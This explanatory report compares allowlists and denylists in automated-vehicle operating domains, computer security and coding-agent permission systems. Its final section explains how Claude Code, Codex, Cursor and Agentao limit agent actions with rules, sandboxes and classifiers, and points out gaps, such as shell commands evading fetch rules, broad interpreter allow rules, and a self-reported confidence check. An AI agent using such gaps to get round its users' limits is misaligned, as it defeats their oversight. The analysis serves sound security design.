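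Authors can also confuse a rule with the condition it is supposed to produce. Shakeri gives an example of a system that may operate only on motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", then formalises this to mean that no pedestrian is present. A map can confirm the prohibition, but only sensors or a report from somebody else can confirm the absence of pedestrians. Connected Places Catapult warns that the rules of the road cannot be reliably inferred from the behaviour of road users, or the behaviour from the rules. Roadworks, for example, put people on foot on roads that pedestrians may not use.

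The choice of terms can make a definition easier to obey. Connected Places Catapult suggests that a definition could describe weather by its physical properties, such as the amount of rain, or by its effect on sensors, such as how far the vehicle can see. Weather forecasts do not provide the physical detail a definition would need, and a vehicle may have trouble telling 10 mm of rain an hour from 12. It can probably tell more easily that it can't see 50 metres ahead. But the same weather may affect different sensors differently, so a limit based on how far a camera can see may not suit a vehicle that relies on radar.

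### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo reported that its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the company describes six events in Phoenix where cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

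Waymo attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone" and to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure, which could happen in either mode. The second could happen even if the car recognised the cones, because another goal can override a correct boundary. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June, and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

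The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

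California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones were "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn.

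Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. The second covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had no remedy by the end of the month. According to Rivers, each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

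Entering these closures was probably a wrongful admission whatever Waymo's written domain contained, because it is hard to imagine a domain that deliberately includes lanes full of construction workers. A more careful list would not have helped a car that mistook a closed lane for an open one.

Waymo responded to the freeway problem by excluding all freeways. A car may fail to recognise a closed lane, but it can identify freeways from its map, so the exclusion reliably keeps it out of closed freeway lanes. Waymo handled flooding similarly, by keeping cars away from places and times with a raised risk. These broader exclusions reduce wrongful admissions but cause many wrongful refusals, because most stretches of freeway have no closed lanes and many roads with a flood risk are dry.

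### How much driving a limit removes

Public measurements of how much a restricted domain excludes are scarce. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a parameter, *δ*, for the fraction of typical traffic scenarios that remains after a developer restricts the domain. The paper sets *δ* to 0.3 for a vehicle that operates only in fair weather and at moderate speeds. That would exclude 70% of those scenarios, but the figure is an assumption to illustrate the model, and a share of scenarios is not the same as a share of driving time or of road.

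Waymo's filings provide some real numbers on availability, although nobody collected them for that purpose. The restriction that began on 19 May kept cars off freeways for 37 days before service started to resume. In November, Waymo paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the pause did not affect the other eight.

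These figures count days, so they do not show how many trips the company lost or whether other trips took longer. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that Waymo sent its cars by other routes during the earlier restriction, which might have lengthened journeys. Before Waymo's cars could use highways, passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow cross-city rides.

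A limit that removes a small share of the road can also block a much larger share of trips. Suppose a trip has ten stretches of road, each with an independent 95% chance of being inside the domain. The chance that the whole trip is inside is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A limit that removes 5% of the road therefore blocks about 40% of these trips unless the vehicle can find a way around. Real restrictions tend to cluster, since rain falls on neighbouring streets at the same time, so they block fewer trips than this for the same share of road.

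A domain can also break into separate pieces. Vehicles driven remotely by a person need a network connection, and *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) describes how patchy coverage can split their domain into "ODD-Islands", where a vehicle on one may be unable to reach the next. Automated vehicles can drive without a connection, but have more trouble with events that are hard to predict, such as temporary changes to the road. The proposed solution is to combine the two, so that each covers some of the other's gaps. That could recover some of the lost service, although the construction site in Brettin and colleagues' example shows how much then depends on the connection.

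### Road-by-road clearances in NDS.Live

Another way to handle conditions that a vehicle cannot perceive is to check them elsewhere and send the vehicle the result. The NDS Association, an industry group that develops map data standards for cars, describes such a scheme in its *NDS.Live Specification* (2026). A server marks map features, such as roads or individual lanes, as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for automated driving. The vehicle must not activate its automated driving system on a PROHIBITED feature. On an ALLOWED feature, it still carries out its own safety check with its sensors before activating the system.

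A clearance can depend on the time of day or the day of the week. For instance, a motorway system might be allowed only outside peak hours, or barred from a reversible lane at certain times. The specification covers more than 26 standard types of driving automation, from SAE level 0 to level 4, and manufacturers can add their own, so the same lane can be open to one system and closed to another.

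The server can use information the vehicle lacks, including data from infrastructure and from other vehicles in the fleet. It could prohibit a closed lane before a car reaches the cones and has to interpret them. Vehicles can also send sensor data back to the server, so after one car encounters a closure, the next might be able to avoid it.

The system operates only in situations that the server allows and the vehicle's sensors also accept. Adding the sensor check to the server's decision can remove wrongful admissions and cannot add any. But it can add wrongful refusals, since a cautious sensor check may reject a lane that the server correctly allowed.

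The scheme depends on someone reporting the closure in time. Waymo's June remedy also included operational changes to identify planned construction zones, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. It is unclear whether those closures were on the company's maps. A rolling traffic break is even harder to map, because officers may start one at short notice and are moving while they carry it out.

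California has adopted a cruder form of the same idea for emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter and must leave if already inside. These zones work as a denylist that can change while the vehicles are on the road, and a vehicle can comply without recognising the fire or flood that prompted the restriction.

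The NDS Association's description does not cover roads marked neither allowed nor prohibited. If a manufacturer treats unmarked roads as prohibited, its vehicles can't use a new bypass until someone updates the server. If it treats them as allowed, its vehicles can use the bypass on the day it opens, but they have only their own sensors to check it.

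## Why has computer security preferred to list what is allowed?

The standard advice in computer security is to refuse anything the rules do not mention. Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on shared computers. They argued that people tend to notice a mistake in the rules sooner when it causes a wrongful refusal than when it causes a wrongful admission, which was also true of the shuttle.

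The advice is easier to follow for network connections than for the programs on people's computers, because the list of legitimate programs is longer and changes whenever somebody installs an update.

### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder give eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Users start without access, and the rules describe when they get it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

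The principle responds to the difficulty of proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use. To prove this, its designers must show that they anticipated every possible threat. With a list of permissions, they can instead justify each entry, such as a clerk's permission to read a particular file. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer if nobody can reach those.

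Their argument about mistakes relies on ordinary work testing some rules and not others. People keep trying to open the files they need, so they soon notice any missing permission. They rarely try to open files they shouldn't have access to, so they don't discover a missing prohibition.

Suppose a company keeps 1,000 files on a server, and its staff should be able to read 100 of them. The administrator can allow those 100 or forbid the other 900, and in either case forgets one entry in twenty. The allowlist then wrongly refuses 5 files, and staff report each one the first time they need it. The denylist wrongly exposes 45 files, and the first person to notice may be a thief. If staff needed 900 files instead, the allowlist would wrongly refuse 45 and the denylist would wrongly expose 5. But staff would still report the refusals, and the 5 exposed files might stay exposed for years.

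Saltzer and Schroeder think their principles work best as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review.

### When a refusal is silent or harmful

A wrongful refusal comes to light quickly only if someone wants what was refused, knows it is missing, and can tell whoever keeps the list. When a background program is blocked, there may be no such person. NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) warns that application control, which lets a computer run only approved programs, may treat a newly patched program as unknown and block it. Somebody will complain the same morning if their word processor is blocked, but nobody may notice that a nightly backup program has been blocked until they need a backup.

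Logs can show such refusals. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises on cyber security, recommends recording both blocked and allowed programs, with the file name, time and user. In principle, a log of allowed programs could also show which ones should have been blocked, and this would weaken the case for denying by default. But the administrator reading it would have to recognise a harmful program that no rule had flagged. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that records could replace prevention, because a clever attacker can erase the evidence.

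A refusal can also do harm when everyone notices it. Saltzer and Schroeder call a wrongful refusal "a safe situation", but they also count unauthorised denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation. A hospital that can't open a patient's record has the same problem whether an intruder or a missing allowlist entry caused it. NIST is also cautious about industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, because they must keep working even during an attack. Engineers therefore need to test carefully whether application control might block something harmless.

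Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. A door locked to everyone by default would protect the stock better but would trap people in a fire. A driverless car that stops on a motorway is a similar case, because stopping is itself an action with risks.

An allowlist can also grant access it shouldn't, without anyone noticing, when an entry stays on it too long. NIST describes lists that identify each program by its cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file's contents. When a new version comes out, an administrator must add its hash and remove the old one. Users complain if the new hash is missing, because the program won't start, but nobody has a reason to complain if the old hash remains, even though it lets a version with known vulnerabilities run.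 Complaints therefore tend to make an allowlist longer, and an organisation needs some other routine, such as a yearly review, to shorten it.

### Firewalls and "default permit"

A firewall controls which connections can pass between a network and the internet. According to Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), network managers at first blocked incoming telnet and rlogin, two services for logging in to a computer remotely, and FTP, a service for transferring files, and let everything else in. Ranum, who had written a firewall product in 1994, calls this policy "default permit" and lists it first, as the bad idea that turns up most often. Whenever somebody found a flaw in a service the firewall allowed, the managers had to decide whether to block that service before an attacker got in.

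Connections arrive at one of 65,536 numbered ports. A company that runs a website and receives email might need two of them. If its firewall denies by default, the company opens those two. If it allows by default and blocks three old services, 65,533 remain open. No program is listening on most of them, but if an employee installs a database for a quick test, outsiders may be able to reach it immediately. Under default denial, they can't reach it until someone opens the port.

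The taxonomy does not grow in this case, because the port numbers are fixed, but the set of programs that use them changes. A permissive rule can therefore become more dangerous even if the list and the vocabulary stay the same.

Ranum applied the same idea to a bank's website. The client wanted to recognise and divert known attacks, but Ranum persuaded it to list every correctly formed address on the site and send all other requests to a locked-down server that held only images and error pages. Ranum reports that the site "has withstood the test of time quite well". This is one anecdote from the system's designer, but the approach suited a bank because a bank knows all the addresses on its own website.

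Default denial also suits incoming traffic, because a company usually knows which services it offers to the public. It is harder to apply to outgoing traffic, because employees visit new websites every day and each refusal interrupts somebody's work. In 2005, after a decade of computer worms, Ranum found that most networks still had an open core, where machines could connect to each other freely.

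### Malware signatures and "enumerating badness"

Traditional antivirus software is the main example of a denylist in computing. It blocks any file that matches a signature, which is a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, and lets the rest run. It therefore cannot stop a new worm until the software's maker has obtained a copy, written a signature and sent that signature to customers.

Ranum calls listing what is forbidden "enumerating badness" and objects to it mainly because harmful programs far outnumber legitimate ones. A typical antivirus package in 2005 recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, so the denylist was some 2,500 times as long as an allowlist would have been. Industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month, so a customer who updated the signatures weekly would have been exposed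 to between about 45 and 160 new threats by the end of each week. Ranum's remedy was to list the 30 programs and let nothing else run.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets one person's computer against all the malware in the world. A company with thousands of employees has to list every program that any of them needs. Ranum anticipates an executive's objection that nobody could know all the programs on a large network, and replies that a chief technology officer needs at least a vague idea of them for planning. But an allowlist has to identify each program exactly. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, has "major issues" with the essay but calls the principle of allowing only what is good "a great idea".

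Ranum also mentions, with some scorn, that customers buy denylists because someone else maintains the list for $29.95 a year. This is a real advantage, since the same virus is harmful on everybody's computer and one company can write a signature once and sell it to millions of customers. A dentist's surgery and a law firm need different programs, so each has to do at least part of the work on its own allowlist. The denylist's advantage shrinks when attackers write malware for a single victim, because the antivirus company may never see a copy. For this reason, NIST considers application control potentially much more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware.

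Ranum's firewall product used a third approach for its logs, which Ranum called "artificial ignorance". The software discarded the entries that Ranum knew to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, rather than searching for known signs of trouble. Ranum says this revealed errors that nobody would have thought to look for. An uninteresting entry that was missing from the list took only a little of the administrator's attention, so the list could be useful before it was complete.

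### Application control

According to NIST, application control products can block a program that isn't on a list, let it run, or ask the user or an administrator. Most also have an audit mode, which lets every program run and records it. NIST strongly recommends testing a product in this mode first, partly to see what happens when somebody installs an update.

The administrator must choose how the rules identify a program, and every method has a weakness:

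| Rule identifies a program by | When the program is updated | What else the rule may admit |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The new version is blocked until someone adds its hash | Old versions with known flaws, until someone removes their hashes |
| Publisher's digital signature | The new version runs | The publisher's other programs, and old versions with known flaws |
| Folder | The new version runs | Any file that someone manages to save in the folder |

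Rules based on publishers and folders need less upkeep because each entry is broad, like "rainfall" in a driving domain. NIST describes another way to reduce upkeep, in which an administrator declares a program such as the patch installer a "trusted updater" and the allowlisting software then approves every file that program adds. If an attacker takes over the updater, the allowlisting software will approve the attacker's files too.

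ASD's *Implementing application control* (2025) sets minimum standards. Offering staff a portal of approved programs doesn't count as application control, and neither does checking a program's reputation online. ASD accepts all three kinds of rule in the table, provided publisher rules also name the product and the system's permissions stop people from tampering with approved folders. It rejects rules based on file names because anyone can rename a file.

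ASD's sample rules for AppLocker, an older Windows tool, show how much a practical allowlist can rely on exceptions. The rules are restrictive for the computer as a whole but permissive inside the main Windows folder, where everybody can run any program except those in five subfolders, including the one for temporary files. The rules for scripts have eleven exceptions. ASD presumably chose these subfolders because ordinary users can save files in them. If a later version of Windows adds another such subfolder, programs in it will run until somebody adds it to the exceptions.

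Attackers can also misuse programs that belong on the list. Windows includes tools that can run other code, and most allowlists approve them because they come from Microsoft. Security specialists call attacks with such tools "living off the land". ASD therefore tells organisations to add Microsoft's blocklist of these programs and to keep their antivirus software. An allowlist controls which programs start, but it gives little protection if an approved program will carry out almost any instruction, as a shell on an AI agent's allowlist would.

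People also weaken allowlists that get in their way. NIST warns that if users can easily bypass allowlisting software, some will do so to run what they want. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "psychological acceptability" requires a mechanism to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. This principle complicates their argument for default denial, because a visible refusal lets the administrator correct the list but also annoys the user. An administrator who gets many complaints may approve everything from a publisher instead of the one program that somebody needed.

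### Evidence from Australian government bodies

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) contains some of the few public figures on how many organisations manage to run application control. ASD surveys Australian government bodies each year about eight security measures, the Essential Eight, and grades each measure from Level 0 to Level 3. The share that reached at least Level 2 for application control was 57% in 2022–23, 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25.

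The fall of 21 percentage points is partly due to a stricter standard. In November 2023, ASD began requiring a yearly review of the rules and the use of Microsoft's blocklist for Level 2. Some bodies therefore lost their grade even though they still had an allowlist, because they lacked the denylist that ASD now also required. According to ASD's *Application control*, Level 3 requires a further blocklist, for drivers with known vulnerabilities.

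Level 2 has been compulsory for one class of government body since July 2022. The latest survey had 180 respondents, of which 101 belonged to that class. If the 48% refers to all respondents, 86 or 87 of them reached Level 2, so at least 14 of the 101 fell short three years after the requirement began. The number is probably much higher, since some of the bodies that reached Level 2 will have had no obligation to do so.

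This suggests that application control is hard to run to a high standard, but not unusually hard. It came sixth of the eight measures in 2024–25. The best result was 81%, for restricting macros (small programs inside Office documents), and the worst was 34%, for multi-factor authentication. Old equipment may explain some of the difficulty, since 59% of respondents said it had affected their ability to carry out the Essential Eight.

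The survey uses self-reported data from organisations and measures deployment rather than attacks prevented. ASD calls application control one of the most effective ways to protect a system, but gives no infection rates to support this. NIST says that costs may vary widely and that organisations will need dedicated staff. It adds that a product needing more upkeep can still be cheaper in the long run if it prevents more incidents, which is plausible but not a measurement.

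Later figures may be hard to compare with these. In October 2026, ASD launched the ASD Essentials to succeed the Essential Eight and said it would maintain both during a transition period. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, the new framework drops the ladder of maturity levels and has organisations report on each area separately.

### Conditions that favour default denial

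The better default depends on what share of unlisted requests are legitimate and how much harm each kind of error does. Let *q* be that share, *R* the average harm from refusing a legitimate request, and *A* the average harm from admitting a harmful one. The average harm per unlisted request is then *qR* if the system denies by default and (1 − *q*)*A* if it allows by default. Denying by default does less harm when *qR* < (1 − *q*)*A*, or equivalently when *q* < *A*/(*A* + *R*).

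If wrongly admitting a request does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, refusing all unlisted requests does less harm on average unless more than 99.9% of them are legitimate. If it does only ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 91%.

A small and stable set of legitimate uses keeps *q* low, because the author can list nearly all of them and the list stays accurate. NIST's example is a public kiosk that runs a web browser and some security software, where almost any other program is unwanted. NIST finds application control practical on centrally managed computers with a consistent workload, but generally not feasible on home and small-office computers, which nobody manages centrally. It is often infeasible on phones too, since people buy them partly for the wide choice of apps.

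An adversary, unlike the hail a shuttle might encounter, also lowers *q* by seeking out whatever the list omits. Suppose a denylist blocks 99% of the harmful requests that arrive by accident. An attacker can keep trying different requests until one gets through, which would take about 100 attempts on average if each has an independent 1% chance. Saltzer and Schroeder make a similar point about passwords: a computer that tries a million a second would get through all 456,976 possible four-letter passwords in less than half a second.

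*R* stays low if refusals are easy to notice and do little harm. When a user can report a blocked program and have it running within the hour, an omission from the list causes a short delay, and adding the program prevents a repeat. If the request takes three weeks, or the blocked program controls a pump, the omission may do more harm than the attack that the rule was meant to prevent.

These conditions don't always occur together. NIST notes that industrial control systems are easier to cover with an allowlist than ordinary office computers, because they often run a short, fixed list of programs. But a wrongful refusal on an industrial control system can do serious harm. On a programmer's computer, a refusal does little harm and is easy to notice, but the programmer may create a new, unlisted program every few minutes by compiling code.

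## How do permission lists for an agent's tools, commands and websites work?

No list can cover every action possible on a programmer's computer, so the owner of a coding agent usually writes short lists of actions to allow, refuse or submit to a person for approval, and leaves everything else to a default. The model only proposes actions, and an ordinary program around it, the runtime, checks each proposal against the lists to determine whether to carry it out. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, notes that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

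### From the model's request to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model decides that it needs new sample data, and asks to use the shell with this command:

`curl https://example.com/data.json > tests/data.json`

The program `curl` downloads the file at a web address, and the `>` sign saves the result under the name that follows. A rule could stop this request at any of six levels:

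| Level | What a rule can check in this request |
|---|---|
| Tool name | The agent wants to use the shell |
| Arguments | Values that accompany the request, such as a time limit |
| Command text | The command starts with `curl` |
| File path | The command writes to `tests/data.json` |
| Network address | The command contacts `example.com` |
| Operating system | The running program may reach only certain files and addresses |

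Rules about tool names are the least precise. If a Claude Code user denies the shell as a whole, Claude Code hides that tool from the model, so the model cannot call it. Deny rules can use a wildcard to cover many tools at once, such as every tool that connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for attaching outside tools to agents. Allow rules can use a wildcard only after the name of a particular MCP server, and the wildcard also allows any tools the server's owner adds later.

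Arguments are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool. Claude Code's general rules about single arguments can deny a call or require the user's approval, but they can't allow a call, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. If the model leaves an argument out, no rule about that argument matches, not even one that covers every possible value.

A Claude Code rule for `curl *` matches any command whose text begins with `curl`. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares a command with a rule word by word from the start. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` because the `--repo` option comes between `pr` and `view`.

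Permission to run a program does not include permission to write to every file. When a `curl` command would write to `tests/data.json`, Claude Code checks that path against the user's rules for editing files, even if another rule allows `curl`. A rule about `example.com` applies only to Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages, so a `curl` command in the shell can still contact the site.

A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, closes that gap. The University of Vermont's guidance for staff and students who use Claude Code explains that Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, whereas the core of the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. A rule against reading a secrets file covers `cat`, a common program for displaying files, but not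 a Python script that opens the file itself, while the sandbox can stop both. Teaching slides from UT Austin accordingly separate what an agent can access from when it must ask for permission.

Claude Code matches allow rules more strictly than deny rules. It runs a command that joins several others without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but blocks the whole command if any part is forbidden. An allow rule applies to a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. A deny rule for `rm`, which deletes files, still matches when any variable assignment comes before the command, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones.

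### The decision function in Agentao

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write this kind of check as a function. Agentao is an open-source runtime for agents that work mainly on the user's own computer, and its decision function is

*D* : *T* × *A* × Σ × *P* → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}.

Here *T* is the set of tools, *A* the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the session, and *P* the permission policy. PROMPT means a person, or the application that contains the agent, must confirm the action.

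Each rule in the policy has four parts: a condition on the tool's name, a condition on the arguments, a condition on the session's state, and a result. The rule matches if all three conditions hold. The runtime then works through these steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. Deny the action if a built-in safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. Deny it if the session is read-only and the tool can change things.
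3. Deny it if it matches a restriction on this particular run.
4. Go through the rules of the user or the surrounding application in order, and return the result of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules that belong to the current permission mode, such as "workspace-write".
6. If nothing has matched, prompt if the tool carries a confirmation flag, and allow the action if it does not.

In the last step, if a tool is registered and no rule covers what the agent wants to do with it, the action goes ahead by default unless somebody set the flag. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative because it refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. Agentao is therefore restrictive about unknown tools but permissive about unlisted uses of registered ones. Whoever registers a tool chooses its default, and forgetting to set the flag has the same effect as choosing to allow the action.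 The designer of a Pkl template similarly chooses a default for each field of a driving domain.

The conditions on arguments can be specific. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that answers customers' support tickets may send a reply only if the request contains a confidence value of at least 0.9. Otherwise the runtime denies the request, and the reply can remain a draft. This rule is easy to enforce, but how well it limits the agent depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. The model proposes the arguments, including the confidence value, so an overconfident model would pass the check.

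Jin and colleagues described the system's design but did not measure how accurately it enforces permissions or how much it slows an agent down.

### Why the order of evaluation matters

Suppose a user allows all `git` commands, which manage versions of code, and separately wants to confirm `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. A push matches both rules. Another user denies every `aws` command, which controls Amazon's cloud services, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. The result in each case depends on how the runtime resolves the conflict:

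| Runtime | Method | `git push` | `aws s3 ls` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentao, user's rules | First match in the list | Runs if the allow rule comes first | Runs if the allow rule comes first |
| Claude Code | Deny, then ask, then allow | Asks | Refuses |
| Codex | Strictest match | Asks | Refuses |
| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask | Runs | Refuses |

Rule precedence in Claude Code and Codex is described differently, but both apply the strictest matching rule, even when another is more specific. Docker's agent runtime, according to its *Permissions* manual, puts allow rules ahead of ask rules, so a broad allow rule for `git` would override a rule that asks for confirmation before a push. A user who moves a list from Claude Code to Docker's agent could therefore lose a confirmation step without changing any rules.

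The order of the list doesn't matter under the strictest-match method, because the decision is the strictest result among all matching rules, ranked allow < prompt < deny. Adding a deny rule can therefore only tighten the policy. Adding an allow rule can change the outcome only for requests that no other rule matches, which would otherwise get the default.

These properties are useful when several people write rules for the same agent. A company, a project team and an individual programmer may each have a settings file for Claude Code, and if one file denies an action, the others cannot allow it. With first-match rules, somebody would have to decide whose list comes first. Agentao gets some of the same protection by checking the restrictions on a run before any allow rules. Jin and colleagues explain that broader allow rules should not override task-specific restrictions.

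The disadvantage is that users cannot make exceptions to a ban. To permit `aws s3 ls`, the user in the example has to replace the ban on `aws` with a list of narrower bans, and any dangerous `aws` command missing from that list is handled by the default rule. Under a first-match method, the user could put the exception above the ban. Claude Code offers a limited workaround for files. A ban on reading `*.env`, followed in the same settings file by the entry `!sample.env`, blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception has no effect if it comes before the ban.

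Even within one product, layers can differ in whether allow or deny rules take precedence. According to the University of Vermont, deny rules take precedence in Claude Code's permission rules, but in its sandbox a list of readable paths overrides a list of unreadable ones. Users can therefore widen what shell commands may read, but cannot override their institution's ban on the file-reading tool. If neither an organisation's managed settings nor a business login applies, however, an add-on that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse.

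Allow rules need more care when they come from a stranger. A downloaded project may contain its own settings file. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in that file immediately because they can only restrict, but it applies the allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder.

### Five requests under three defaults

Suppose a coding agent has three rules:

- Allow `npm test`, which runs the tests of a JavaScript project.
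- Ask before `git push`.
- Deny reading `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys.

The agent makes five requests. The fourth is to run the tests and, if they pass, push the code. The fifth is to install a package for handling dates, which no rule mentions.

| Request | Matching rules | Default: allow | Default: ask | Default: deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Run | Run | Run |
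| `git push origin main` | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Read `.env` | Deny | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `npm test && git push` | Allow and ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `npm install date-fns` | None | Run | Ask | Refuse |

The runtime splits the fourth request into its two commands and applies the stricter result to the whole request. If the agent instead joined the allowed test command to the unlisted installation command, the combined command would get the default result.

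Only the last row depends on the default, but the five requests are not a fair sample of an agent's work. An agent that repairs a program may search files, compile code, start a local server and write small scripts, none of which these rules mention. If 80 of its 100 requests are unlisted, the default determines the outcome of those 80.

Claude Code has three permission modes that roughly match the columns. In `bypassPermissions` mode, unlisted actions run. In Manual mode, most of them need the user's approval, and in `dontAsk` mode Claude Code blocks any that would have needed it. Anthropic recommends `dontAsk` for restricted environments and for automated pipelines, where nobody is there to approve actions.

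The match is imperfect in two ways. First, `dontAsk` never waits for an answer, so it also refuses requests that match an ask rule. Of the five requests above, it would run only the tests. Second, ask rules should still work in `bypassPermissions`, because they come before the permission mode in the order of checks that Anthropic gives for its developer kit.

Claude Code also has a built-in allowlist. Read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing files, normally run without approval in every mode, even when the user's rules don't mention them. So if a user writes three rules and chooses to deny everything else, the agent can still take many more actions than those rules allow.

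### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Agent makers have moved away from treating all unlisted actions alike. In March 2026, Claude Code still asked before every file write and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls "purposefully conservative". Claude Code now starts in auto mode in ordinary terminal sessions and in the VS Code editor, with a few exceptions, such as older models and organisations with a configuration for health data.

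In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then runs read-only actions and most edits in the working folder without further checks, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier starts with a long list of things to block, such as running code straight from the internet or destroying files that existed before the session, and also has a list of things to allow, such as installing packages that the project already declares. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

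The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. When Claude Code itself sends the request, it leaves out the results of those calls, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company changed the default because users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the commands still reach the classifier.

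The default also depends on whether a person is present. When a script starts Claude Code without a user, recent versions begin in Manual mode, and any call that needs approval fails unless a rule or the developer's own code approves it. An unlisted action may therefore go to the classifier when a programmer is at the terminal but fail during an unattended overnight run.

Codex relies more on the sandbox. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, Codex may read and edit files and run commands in the current project without asking, but has no network access. It asks the user before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. Users can have a reviewing model answer these requests instead. In a folder without version control, where changes are harder to undo, Codex recommends read-only access.

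If a Codex command rule has a pattern but no decision, Codex treats it as "allow" and runs matching commands outside the sandbox without asking. Someone who lists a dangerous command but forgets to add "forbidden" therefore gives the agent permission to run it. Rule writers can attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, which can catch a faulty pattern but would not catch a missing decision.

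Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, combines the two approaches. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Auto-review became the recommended default on 29 May 2026. Cursor had retired a mode called Ask Every Time a week earlier. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a call on the user's allowlist runs immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits, and everything else goes to a classifier. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can read files on the user's machine, such as a script the agent is about to run. This gives it more information, but also exposes it to anything somebody has written in those files.

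The package installation from the example would probably meet a different response in each product:

| Agent | Default for unlisted actions | `npm install date-fns` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, late 2026 | Reads and edits in the working folder run, and a classifier decides most others | The classifier decides |
| Codex, June 2026 | Actions inside the sandbox run, and the user decides about the rest | Codex asks the user, because the command needs the network |
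| Cursor, October 2026 | Shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and a classifier decides the rest | It runs in the sandbox, because the package site is on Cursor's network list |

All three draw a boundary around the project and are permissive inside it, much as Felske and colleagues recommend for farm machinery. This means nobody has to list every command an agent may use on the project's files. The boundary limits what an unlisted command can damage, but it doesn't protect the project itself.

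Some makers still have their agents ask the user for approval. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a Default Approvals mode, in which the company's agent stops to ask before any tool call that could have side effects. Approving a tool once typically covers it for the rest of the chat, so even in this mode one approval can allow later actions that the user hasn't seen.

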